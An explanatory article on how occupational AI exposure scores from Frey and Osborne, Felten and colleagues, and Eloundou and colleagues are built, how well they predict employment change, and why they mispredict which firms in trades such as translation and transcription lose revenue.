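# Why occupational AI exposure scores mispredict which businesses are displaced

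## What does an exposure score measure, and when is a business displaced?

An AI exposure score rates how much of an occupation's work artificial intelligence could do or speed up. Researchers score hundreds of occupations at a time. Three sets of scores are often cited: one from 2013 by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, one from 2021 by Edward Felten and co-authors, and one in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues. Frey and Osborne put 47% of US jobs at risk of automation. *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of around 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%.

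The IMF, the European Parliament and US Senate proposals have all cited the 80% paper, according to *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), a post from the AI company Cohere. Many readers treat exposure figures as forecasts of who will lose work, and can then easily assume that companies selling "exposed" work will lose their customers.

Five trades allow a check on that step: translation, illustration, home staging, transcription and customer service. Home staging means furnishing a home for sale, either with real furniture or by adding furniture to the photographs. In each trade, people sell work that AI can now do at least in part, and firms can fare differently from workers.

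### Tasks, occupations and the database behind the scores

A task is a piece of work, such as proofreading a translation. A job is the set of activities that one person performs, and an occupation is a group of jobs that share certain defining tasks. US statistical agencies sort paid work with the Standard Occupational Classification, which has 867 detailed occupations and assigns people to them mainly by the work they do. In *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of a coronary care unit staff nurse, who is classified as a registered nurse. A separate system classifies industries. A translator on a bank's staff and a translator at a translation agency therefore share an occupation, even though their employers sell different things.

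Most exposure scores draw on O*NET, a public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It describes the tasks, abilities and skills of 923 occupations and contains more than 19,000 task statements. Researchers like it because it is free, detailed and uniform across the economy.

O*NET's entry for *Interpreters and Translators*, an example of the data behind exposure scores, treats the two professions as one occupation with 17 tasks. Some tasks involve text, such as translating written material or checking terminology, and others involve being there in person, such as interpreting speech or travelling with tourists. Only one, discussing requirements with clients and setting fees, has much to do with commerce. The entry doesn't cover agencies, what they charge or who buys from them.

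The data on workers also have gaps. The employment and wage data that Eloundou and colleagues joined to their scores mostly cover employees, so they leave out many freelance translators and illustrators. Home stagers are even harder to track. The Department of Labor provides no salary information for them, according to Firsthand's careers guide *Home Stagers*.

### What "exposed" does and does not say

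For Eloundou and colleagues, a task is exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half at the same quality. An occupation's score combines the ratings of its tasks. (The three sets of scores differ a good deal in construction.)

If a translator needs eight hours for a long contract and could do it in four with a machine draft, the task is exposed. The score does not show whether the translator will then handle two contracts a day, earn half as much for each, or lose the client. Eloundou and colleagues called exposure a proxy for economic impact that does not separate AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them, and they did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology. Frey and Osborne wrote in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that their study, the source of the 47% figure, "wasn't even a prediction."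 It estimated what computers could technically do over an unspecified number of years and did not try to count the jobs that would be lost.

Exposure scores have spread more widely than their caveats. Imas and Shukla (2026), in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, describe how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a dashboard of exposed occupations over a weekend and, after it went viral, had to explain that it did not forecast which jobs would disappear. They argue that people who hear a job is "80% exposed" imagine 80% of it disappearing.

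Their own objection to that picture is that an average over tasks treats the tasks as separable, yet in many jobs one badly done task spoils the whole. If AI takes over one of four such tasks, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three and may become more valuable. In a job with a single core task, the worker has no other tasks to shift to. The employer also has a better reason to pay for automation, since automating that one task saves an entire salary. On this reasoning, a long-haul truck driver with a modest score may be in more danger than a management consultant with a high one. This is a plausible argument from a model, but it does establish that two occupations with identical scores need not have the same outcome.

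### Jobs, pay and revenue

Occupational displacement is a fall in an occupation's employment or pay, or in the price of its work, because someone now gets that work done another way. Business displacement is a lasting loss of a firm's revenue or margin because its customers now get the same result another way, so a bad year in a recession does not count. The firm may lose orders, or it may have to charge less for the orders it keeps because customers have an alternative.

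Taxis, an example that does not involve AI, show that the number of people working in an occupation can hold steady or grow while its established businesses face much more competition. A working paper co-written by Frey and announced by the Oxford Martin School (2017) found that when Uber entered a US city, the number of self-employed drivers rose by almost 50% on average, while salaried drivers' wages fell by about 10% compared with cities that Uber had not reached. The published version, *Drivers of disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018), also found the 10% fall in earnings but no significant effect on labour supply. Established owner-drivers, each in effect a one-person firm, faced a surge of new competitors, according to *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

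### The steps from a score to a firm

An exposure score measures only whether AI can do a task. Before a firm loses money as a result, customers must also adopt AI or buy from someone who has, and the price of the work must fall. The outcome then depends on how much the volume of work changes, possibly by a lot, and on whether the gain goes to the customer, the supplier, the supplier's workers or the company selling the AI.

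Uneven adoption of AI considerably weakens the link between exposure and displacement. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 US adults in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they performed and which they used generative AI for. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. Clerical work had high scores but low use, and the suggested reasons (compliance rules, data privacy, modest technical skills) have little to do with what the models can do. The survey asked workers about their own occupations, so it may miss customers who drop a supplier and use a chatbot instead.

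Price depends on rivals as much as on technology. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026) proposes a rating for software companies that starts with how closely AI systems already match the benefit customers pay for. It adds a separate measure of how competitors and platforms use AI to change speed, price and bundling, on the grounds that technical replaceability alone does not determine how much pressure a company faces.

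To turn occupation scores into a score for a firm, researchers usually multiply each occupation's score by its share of the firm's payroll and add up the results, as in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026). This works as a description of the firm's workforce, but it can miss what the firm sells. For example, a translation agency might employ project managers and salespeople and send the translating to freelancers. Its payroll would contain hardly any translators, so its score would mostly reflect project management and sales, even though its customers are paying for translations.

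### Price, volume and who keeps the gain

A unit of sale is what a supplier bills for, and the agency's is the translated word. A transcription company may bill by the minute of audio, an illustrator by the image, and a customer service contractor by the agent's hour or by the resolved case. If AI halves the time each call takes, a contractor billing by the hour loses half its revenue from the same calls at the same hourly price, while one billing by the resolved case loses none until the customer asks for a new contract.

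Suppose the agency translates 1,000,000 words a year at $0.12 each and earns $120,000. Machine translation then drives the price down to $0.05 a word. To keep the same revenue, the agency must sell 2.4 times as many words (0.12 / 0.05). If its volume only doubles, revenue falls to $100,000.

Price elasticity of demand measures how strongly volume responds to price. For small changes, it is the percentage rise in volume divided by the percentage fall in price. This formula is misleading for large changes. If volume doubles after a 58% price cut, it gives an elasticity of about 1.7, which looks like a strong response, but revenue has dropped. A safer definition treats elasticity as an exponent, so volume is multiplied by the ratio of old price to new price, here 2.4, raised to the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, volume grows 2.4 times and revenue is unchanged. Revenue rises if elasticity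 is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

| Words sold at $0.05 | Revenue | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $50,000 | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | $75,000 | 0.46 |
| 2,000,000 | $100,000 | 0.79 |
| 2,400,000 | $120,000 | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | $150,000 | 1.25 |

Real markets sometimes fall in the lower rows. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) examines a large Chinese art platform after hackers leaked an image generator specialised in anime in October 2022. It compares anime orders with orders for wallpaper designs, which the leak did not affect. Average prices for anime fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These are separate estimates that do not multiply together (a 64% price cut on 2.21 times the orders would mean lower revenue), so it would be unwise to calculate an elasticity from them.

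The same reasoning applies to jobs. Imas and Shukla imagine a calculator factory where ten workers each make one calculator a day, until a new tool lets each make ten. If buyers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs, but if lower prices raise sales enough, the factory hires. In their account, the threshold is again an elasticity of 1. It may be higher where AI can also fill the new jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers and people compete for openings. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points at 4 and by 0.3 points at 8.

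These elasticities describe markets, not single firms. Demand for translated words may grow tenfold while a translation agency's orders shrink, if most of the new words go through a free tool or a feature of software the customer already has. Its volume depends on the size of the market and the agency's share of it, and an occupational score doesn't measure that share.

A firm's position also depends on its costs. Suppose the agency used to pay its freelancers $0.07 a word, which left it $50,000 on its million words. Now a machine writes the draft, freelancers correct it for $0.02 a word, and the agency sells two million words at $0.05. Before software costs, the agency keeps $60,000, which is $10,000 more than it used to, even though its revenue has fallen by a sixth. The freelancers' total pay falls from $70,000 to $40,000. If customers learn what the draft costs and bargain the price down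 to $0.03, the agency keeps only $20,000, and most of the gain goes to the customers.

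## How are the Frey–Osborne, Felten and Eloundou scores built?

All three sets of scores start from O*NET, but Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, Felten and colleagues rated human abilities, and Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks. The same occupation can therefore rank near the bottom of one list and much higher on another even if no one made an error.

### Rating whole occupations

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department to identify three kinds of work that machines were unlikely to take over in the next decade or two: perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative work, and work that relies on social skills, such as negotiating or caring for people. They called these "engineering bottlenecks" and measured them with nine O*NET variables. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working positions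 represent perception and handling; originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creativity; and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represent social intelligence. O*NET rates most of these by level. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is a low level, packing oranges quickly is a medium level and open-heart surgery is a high level.

Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each one 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable). An occupation got a 1 only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about, which did not include translators, illustrators or customer service representatives.

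A statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, extended these labels to all 702 occupations in the study. It assumes that each occupation has a hidden "automatability" value, f, and that occupations with similar scores on the nine variables have similar values of f. It estimates each occupation's f from similar labelled occupations, then turns f into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). An f of 0 gives 0.5, an f of 2 gives 0.88 and an f of −3 gives 0.05. Some of the resulting probabilities contradicted the labels used to train the model. For instance, the researchers had labelled surveyors as automatable, but their estimated probability was 0.38.

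When an occupation resembles none of the labelled ones, the model assigns it a probability of one half. A score near 0.5 can therefore mean either that the occupation is a borderline case or that the labelled data included few or no occupations like it.

Frey and Osborne trained the model on a random half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled non-automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. This is a good result, but it shows only that the nine variables can reproduce the researchers' own opinions, whose accuracy no one could test in 2013.

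The 47% is the share of US employment in occupations with a probability above 0.7. Another 19% fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% below 0.3. The figure includes everyone in a high-scoring occupation, so it does not mean that computers could do 47% of all work.

Frey and Osborne acknowledged in their 2013 paper that they considered only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010 and only the replacement of workers, not new demand for labour. They also acknowledged that they could not capture every factor behind a decision to automate. They later denied having made a prediction, but the paper encouraged that reading by describing the probability scale as a rough timeline and calling high-probability occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

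### Rating abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, started with ten AI applications on which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, had tracked scientific progress: abstract strategy games, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition and recognising instrumental music. O*NET describes every occupation by 52 abilities, from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged how closely each application relates to each ability, which produced a number between 0 and 1 for each of the 520 pairs.

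For each ability, Felten and colleagues added up its ten numbers. An ability that relates to every application at 0.5 gets an exposure of 5. The score of an occupation is then a weighted average over its abilities:

occupation score = sum of (ability exposure × level × importance) / sum of (level × importance)

The level and the importance of an ability come from O*NET, and each is divided by its maximum so that they count equally. For example, an invented occupation might use two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 6 and manual dexterity with an exposure of 2. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.1, as they might be for desk work, the score is (4.8 + 0.2) / 0.9, or about 5.6. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, it is 2.8. The published scores use a different scale, on which a typical occupation is close to zero.

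The division matters because some occupations use many more abilities than others. On the undivided sums, surgeons ranked third and physicists fourth. Surgeons ranked high because they need a broad range of physical, sensory and mental abilities, whereas physicists rely heavily on a few mental abilities that relate closely to AI.

Felten and colleagues did not have anyone judge whether AI does the work well, and they deliberately took no position on whether it would replace the worker. They gave the ten applications equal weight and ignored ways the applications might combine. The foundation's tracking project had been less active since 2017.

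After ChatGPT appeared, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, set the weight of every application except language modelling to zero. Telemarketers moved to the top of the list, followed by university teachers of literature, languages and history. A companion version keeps only image generation. The language-modelling scores still had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, which used all ten applications. A likely reason is that all the applications relate most strongly to mental abilities, according to a footnote in the 2021 article. The score therefore largely separates mental work from physical work, and is less informative about which mental work AI does well.

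### Rating tasks

Eloundou and colleagues, three of whose four members worked at OpenAI, applied their halving test to 19,265 O*NET task statements. They counted quality as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Each task gets one of three labels:

- E1, if a chatbot such as ChatGPT is enough to halve the time.
- E2, if a chatbot is not enough, but someone could build software on top of the model that would be.
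- E0, if neither would halve the time, or if the quality would fall.

The raters labeled tasks that need image tools as E3, which the paper counts as E2. They had in mind the GPT-3.5 models then available in ChatGPT.

An occupation then gets three scores. Alpha is the share of its tasks labelled E1. Beta is the E1 share plus half of the E2 share, because complementary software takes further investment. Zeta is the E1 share plus the whole E2 share. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 8 are E1, 6 are E2 and 6 are E0:

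- alpha = 8/20 = 0.40
- beta = (8 + 0.5 × 6)/20 = 0.55
- zeta = (8 + 6)/20 = 0.70

In much of their analysis, Eloundou et al. give tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. If the eight E1 tasks are core and the other twelve supplemental, alpha rises to 0.57, beta to 0.68 and zeta to 0.79.

The headline figure depends heavily on which of the three scores is used. The estimate that 19% of US workers have at least half of their tasks exposed uses beta. In the human ratings, that share is 3% for language models without extra software and 49% with it.

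Humans and an early version of GPT-4 each labelled the tasks. The human raters were the researchers and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. GPT-4 worked from slightly different instructions, which the team had tuned to improve its agreement with the human labels. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 80.8% of the time, but each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, and two raters doing that at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22 for E1, 0.59 for beta and 0.65 for zeta. Agreement was better on whole occupations, where averaging the task ratings partly cancels out differences between raters.

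Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their ratings. Their human raters knew language models but not most of the jobs, and often did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. They mainly rated O*NET's "detailed work activities", broad descriptions that several occupations share. One of these, executing sales or other financial transactions, covers both casino cashiers, who handle money in person, and online merchants, who work entirely on a computer. Humans and GPT-4 also tended to disagree about work where AI could help but several people would have to change their habits, such as meetings, and about work where rules or norms call for human judgement.

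Their more basic worry was that an occupation may not divide neatly into tasks, and that some tasks depend on others being done first. They wrote that if the division misrepresents how people work, the analysis "would largely be invalidated".

### Scores for the five trades

The values below are the published scores for the occupations closest to the five trades. Frey and Osborne give a probability. Felten and colleagues give a score centred near zero; the values here come from the language version, and rank 1 is the most exposed. Eloundou and colleagues give a percentage of tasks, but their paper lists only the five highest-scoring occupations for each measure.

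| Occupation | Frey and Osborne | Felten and colleagues (rank) | Eloundou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 1.352 (78) | Human raters: alpha 76.5, beta 82.4 |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 0.042 | Below 0.13 (lower than 350) | Outside the top five |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 | 0.527 (283) | Outside the top five; among the most variable |
| Interior designers | 0.022 | 0.822 (218) | Outside the top five |
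| Medical transcriptionists | At least 0.57 | 1.196 (135) | Outside the top five |
| Court reporters | 0.50 | 0.903 (206) | GPT-4: alpha 92.9, beta 96.4 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 1.076 (163) | Outside the top five |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column can be compared. Translators are in the middle of Frey and Osborne's range but have the highest human-rated alpha of any occupation. Translators and customer service representatives both score below 0.7 in Frey and Osborne, so neither is part of the 47% of US employment classed there as high risk.

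Frey and Osborne count originality and knowledge of the fine arts as obstacles to automation, so occupations that require a lot of both almost always score low, as illustrators do. They thought highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated "in the next decades", but image generators were on sale within ten years. In the language version of Felten's scores, illustrators score low partly because image generation has a weight of zero, and probably also because they share an occupation code with painters and sculptors, who work with their hands.

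An occupation's score can depend heavily on the rater. GPT-4 gave court reporters a beta of 96.4%. Court reporters aren't in the human raters' top five, where the lowest beta is 77.8%, so their human score must be at least 18 points lower.

The scores also disagree more generally. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their ratings with earlier measures all at once, the Frey–Osborne probabilities had a slightly negative relationship with the new scores, and an older version of the Felten score had almost none. A researcher who calls an occupation "exposed" needs to say which score they mean.

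Some of the trades, most clearly home stagers, have no code. Their nearest relatives in the classification are arguably interior designers, at 0.022 in Frey and Osborne's table, and merchandise displayers and window trimmers, at 0.48, so the choice changes a stager's risk by a factor of about twenty. Someone who adds furniture to photographs is perhaps closer to a graphic designer, at 0.082. People who transcribe interviews or podcasts also fit poorly under medical transcriptionists or court reporters. The best match may be word processors and typists, who rank 286th in the Felten language version.

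### What happens when someone else does the rating

The Eloundou scores depend on a judgement about every task, and GPT-4 made many of those judgements in 2023. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three models released in 2025: ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement on labels fell as low as 57%. Because all three models came out in the same year, progress in AI since 2023 can hardly explain why they differ from one another.

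*Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, published in IZA World of Labor, reports that with GPT-4 included, the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less so, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* The choice of model also changed the estimated effect on county employment from significantly negative to positive and insignificant.

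Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, take this as evidence that the rubric suits GPT-4 in particular, which is plausible because the original team had tuned GPT-4's instructions. They also note that the models in the Yin study disagreed most on supervisors and on occupations that mix mental and physical work. Ratings of purely physical or purely linguistic work varied less. If this pattern holds, a rating for written translation should be more trustworthy than one for a home stager, who both carries sofas and plans rooms.

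Other tests have found that scores vary less with the rater. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models from 2026 rated 17,951 tasks with a different rubric, which first screens out tasks that are physically infeasible for AI. The average occupation scored 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100, depending on the model. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compares nine language models as raters on another index. Whichever model did the rating, the index had a rank correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 with the Felten and Eloundou scores. So the order of occupations seems to depend less on the rater than the level of exposure does, and a carefully written rubric may reduce the differences in level too.

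This agreement is less reassuring for the five trades. The ratings in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* correlate with Eloundou's beta at 0.91 to 0.92, but at only 0.38 to 0.43 among the tasks that pass the physical screen. Much of the agreement between scores therefore comes from separating desk work from physical work, which is easy. Translating a contract, transcribing a recording, drawing on a computer and answering a customer's email would presumably all pass the physical screen, so they fall in the group where the scores agree least.

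Beta gives E2 tasks half credit whoever rates them, and no measurement shows that half is correct. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) varied this credit and recalculated how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. They did this for the 2023 GPT-4 ratings and for their own index, in which seven newer models rated the tasks with the help of news and research passages.

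| Credit for E2 tasks | Workers above 0.5, GPT-4 ratings | Workers above 0.5, newer index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

In the worked example above, the occupation with 20 tasks scores 0.55 with half credit, so all its workers count as exposed. With a credit of 0.25, it scores 0.475 and none of them do, even though the task ratings are the same.

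Most of the gap between the old ratings and the new ones also comes from E2 tasks. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in the classes that need extra software or image tools, while the newer models put only 12% to 24% there. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that the main disagreement is about how much credit to give software that does not exist yet, and they say no data can settle that choice. This matters to suppliers because an E2 label marks work that becomes exposed once someone builds the right software, but the score does not account for who will build it or who already has the customer.

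The newer index also differs in that each model had to split a task into subtasks and label it by the part that takes up most of the time, so a quick automated step could not make a whole task count as exposed. Mouchel and colleagues fitted one version to observed use of Anthropic's Claude as well. In that version, scores fell for court reporters (from 0.96 to 0.21) and other occupations that depend on real-time interaction or physical presence, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The seven models were fairly small and may underrate what larger systems can do, each rated every task only once, and no outside group of people checked the labels.

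Researchers still use the older scores. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a November 2026 study of working conditions, uses the GPT-4 beta scores from 2023 and the Felten scores from 2021. It puts both on a common statistical scale, with the warning that this does not make them equivalent in the technology they cover.

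## Do exposure scores predict which occupations shrink?

Frey and Osborne published their probabilities in 2013, so researchers can compare them with more than a decade of employment data. Occupations with higher probabilities have had only slightly lower employment growth. Tests of the Felten and Eloundou scores cover a much shorter time, because generative AI reached most workplaces only after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Most of these tests have found little or no link between higher scores and lower growth across the whole workforce, but a fairly clear one among workers in their early twenties.

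### Frey and Osborne's probabilities after 2013

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, compared the probabilities with the change in US employment between 2013 and 2018 in 701 occupations, giving large occupations more weight. On average, an occupation with a probability of 0 grew by 13.0% and one with a probability of 1 grew by 6.4%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth. High-risk occupations (above 0.7) still grew by about 7.4%, against 10.9% for the others.

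Since the early 2000s, many economists have used a simpler classification to think about which jobs computers replace. They sort jobs by whether the work is routine, meaning it follows set procedures, and whether it is manual or mental. When Coelli and Borland added these categories to their model, the gap between a probability of 0 and a probability of 1 shrank from 6.6 points to 2.7, which could easily be chance. Routine mental jobs, mostly office and sales work, grew about 9 points less than non-routine mental jobs. The two classifications overlap heavily, with 81% of employment in routine mental jobs falling in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group, compared with 12% in non-routine mental jobs. So the probabilities were broadly right about office work, but they added little to what the routine categories already showed.

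Frey and Osborne's probabilities did worse where they departed from the older categories. They put personal care aides in the high-risk group, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in five years. Frey and Osborne had also argued that work requiring dexterity and awkward positions would resist automation, yet their model tends to give higher probabilities of automation to occupations with more of this work. Employment grew about 6 points less in the third of jobs that need these skills least than in the middle third, roughly as their argument implied, though the top third did no better than the middle. Coelli and Borland trace the model's error to the hand labels for the 70 training occupations.

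In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours automation, ran a similar check over a longer period. ITIF's *Oops* reports a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk and its loss of employment from 2013 to the end of 2021, which means risk accounts for about 7% of the variation in employment loss. Employment of insurance underwriters, near the top of the risk ranking, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, at the bottom, fell by 8.9%. ITIF did not explain how it weighted the occupations, so its result is hard to compare with the Melbourne one, but both are small and have the same sign.

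Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) report in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* that work by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found no significant fall in employment in the occupations those bodies considered highly exposed to AI.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, extends the comparison to 2024. It covers 70 occupations that Microsoft researchers had ranked near the top or bottom for how useful AI is to them, and groups these by Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

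| Frey–Osborne risk | Occupations | Number that shrank, 2019–24 | Average change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or above) | 36 | 21 | −3% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | 11 | −6% |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | 8 | +8% |

Low-risk occupations did better on average, as they had in the earlier tests, but half of them shrank. The averages also count every occupation equally, however few people work in it. The largest rise and the largest fall among the 70 occupations were both in the high-risk group. The number of fashion models, whom Frey and Osborne rated at 0.98, grew by 131%, while the number of telemarketers, rated at 0.99, fell by 51%. Without fashion models, the high-risk average would be about −6%. Average pay rose by more than a fifth in all three groups, so pay gives no sign of displacement that the job counts might have missed.

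### The newer scores across the whole workforce

The labour economist Gad Levanon (2026) tested the Felten and Eloundou scores against the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a federal survey of about 1.1 million workplaces. An occupation can shrink because the industries that employ it are shrinking, so he removed that effect. He grouped jobs by occupation and industry, such as bookkeepers in manufacturing, and estimated how much of each group's growth between 2023 and 2025 was associated with the industry and how much with the occupation. The occupation's part is its growth relative to the average job.

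He then compared this adjusted growth with the exposure scores for 29 groups of white-collar occupations. The correlation was +0.28 for Felten and +0.05 for Eloundou. Widespread displacement would have produced a clearly negative correlation. The Felten score ranks managers, analysts and lawyers among the most exposed, and most of them grew faster than average. Clerical occupations, which are nearer the middle of that ranking, shrank by about 4.8% a year. The Eloundou score puts some clerical work near the top, but it also rates much of the growing professional work highly, so its correlation is close to zero.

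Levanon's conclusion that the exposure measures are broken as predictors of near-term job loss is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. With only 29 groups, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.28 runs from about −0.10 to 0.59, and the interval for 0.05 runs from about −0.32 to 0.41, treating the groups as independent. The results are evidence against a strong link between exposure and shrinking employment, but a modest one could still exist for the Eloundou score. The test also leaves out physical work, so it omits the contrast between desk jobs and manual jobs, which exposure scores capture best.

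Group averages also hide differences between occupations. Combined employment of drafters and engineering technicians fell by only 0.2% a year, but drafters fell by 3% to 8% while technicians grew. Computing is the most exposed of the 22 major occupation groups on the Eloundou measure. Within it, programmers, web developers and software testers declined, while software developers grew by about 2% a year and data scientists by about 17%. Levanon's explanation is that jobs shrink when someone can write the work down as a procedure and check the result.

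The Chicago Fed paper reaches a similar answer using a different kind of score, which the Microsoft researchers derived from 200,000 Copilot conversations. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4.05% in 38 occupations with high AI applicability and fell slightly in 35 with low applicability. This is limited evidence about AI's effect, because few people used generative AI at work for most of those years, and the low-applicability jobs, many of them manual, lost 9.5% of their employment in 2020, compared with 4.2% for the high-applicability jobs. Employment in the high-applicability group peaked in 2023 and dipped slightly in 2024, the last year in the data.

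According to Lund and colleagues, Dominski and Lee (2025) did find a negative link between exposure and employment across all ages. Dominski and Lee built an exposure index that they updated as models improved, and joined it to a monthly household survey. Between early 2023 and early 2025, an extra 10 points of exposure went with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. The survey has few respondents in any one occupation, so its estimates are noisy, and the index is not one of the three sets of scores at issue here.

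### Younger workers

The best evidence that the scores predict changes in employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly data from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and sorted occupations into five equal groups by their GPT-4 beta score from Eloundou and colleagues. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew by 6% to 9%. They then compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that a bad year for a whole company would not count as an effect of AI. In that comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed.

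That 16% figure is no longer their main result. In a revision with data to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) improved how they matched job titles to occupations, and the within-firm estimates changed more than the simpler comparisons did. They now emphasise a comparison that readers can recompute. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The same calculation gave 15% a year earlier.

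The choice of score does not seem to matter much here. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth still fell by 10% to 13% with five alternative measures, including the Felten score and its language version, even though these scores differ on many individual occupations.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, who make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for graduate shares, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths drops from 18 points to 9. If AI replaces what people learn in formal education, this adjustment removes part of the real effect. But if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller number is closer to the truth.

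The ADP sample also differs from national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data and about 2 in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where both are above 20 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration.

These young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, against 6% overall. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more existing staff. The scores therefore point to occupations that have become harder to enter, most of which have not shrunk so far.

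### Predicting unemployment

Employment figures can miss people who lose their jobs and are replaced by others with different skills. Frank, Ahn and Moro therefore tested the scores against unemployment claims from 2010 to 2020. For each occupation, state and month, they calculated unemployment risk, which is the number of people claiming benefits after working in the occupation, divided by those claimants plus the people still working in it. If 300 former office workers in a state claim benefits and 9,700 people there have office jobs, the risk is 3%. Across states and occupations, this risk had a correlation of only −0.13 with an occupation's share of employment, which supports their case for measuring job loss directly.

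No single exposure score predicted unemployment risk well. In the 2023 preprint of the paper, the Frey–Osborne probability explained 0.1% of the variation in unemployment risk, and the best individual score explained 10.7%. A model that combined all the scores explained 29.1%, and Lund and colleagues give 29.8% for the later version. Adding the scores to a model that already included education, skills, season and state raised the explained share by about 18 percentage points.

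Frank, Ahn and Moro take this as a success for exposure scores in combination, but it does not help much in predicting which occupations will shrink. The data end in 2020, before the Eloundou scores existed, so the model fits past unemployment rather than forecasting it. The model also explains differences in the level of risk, and some occupations have high unemployment every year for reasons unrelated to AI, as construction does each winter. Finally, the claims data use only 22 broad occupation groups, and a model with a dozen or so scores has considerable freedom to match the differences between them, whatever the cause.

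### Other explanations for the declines

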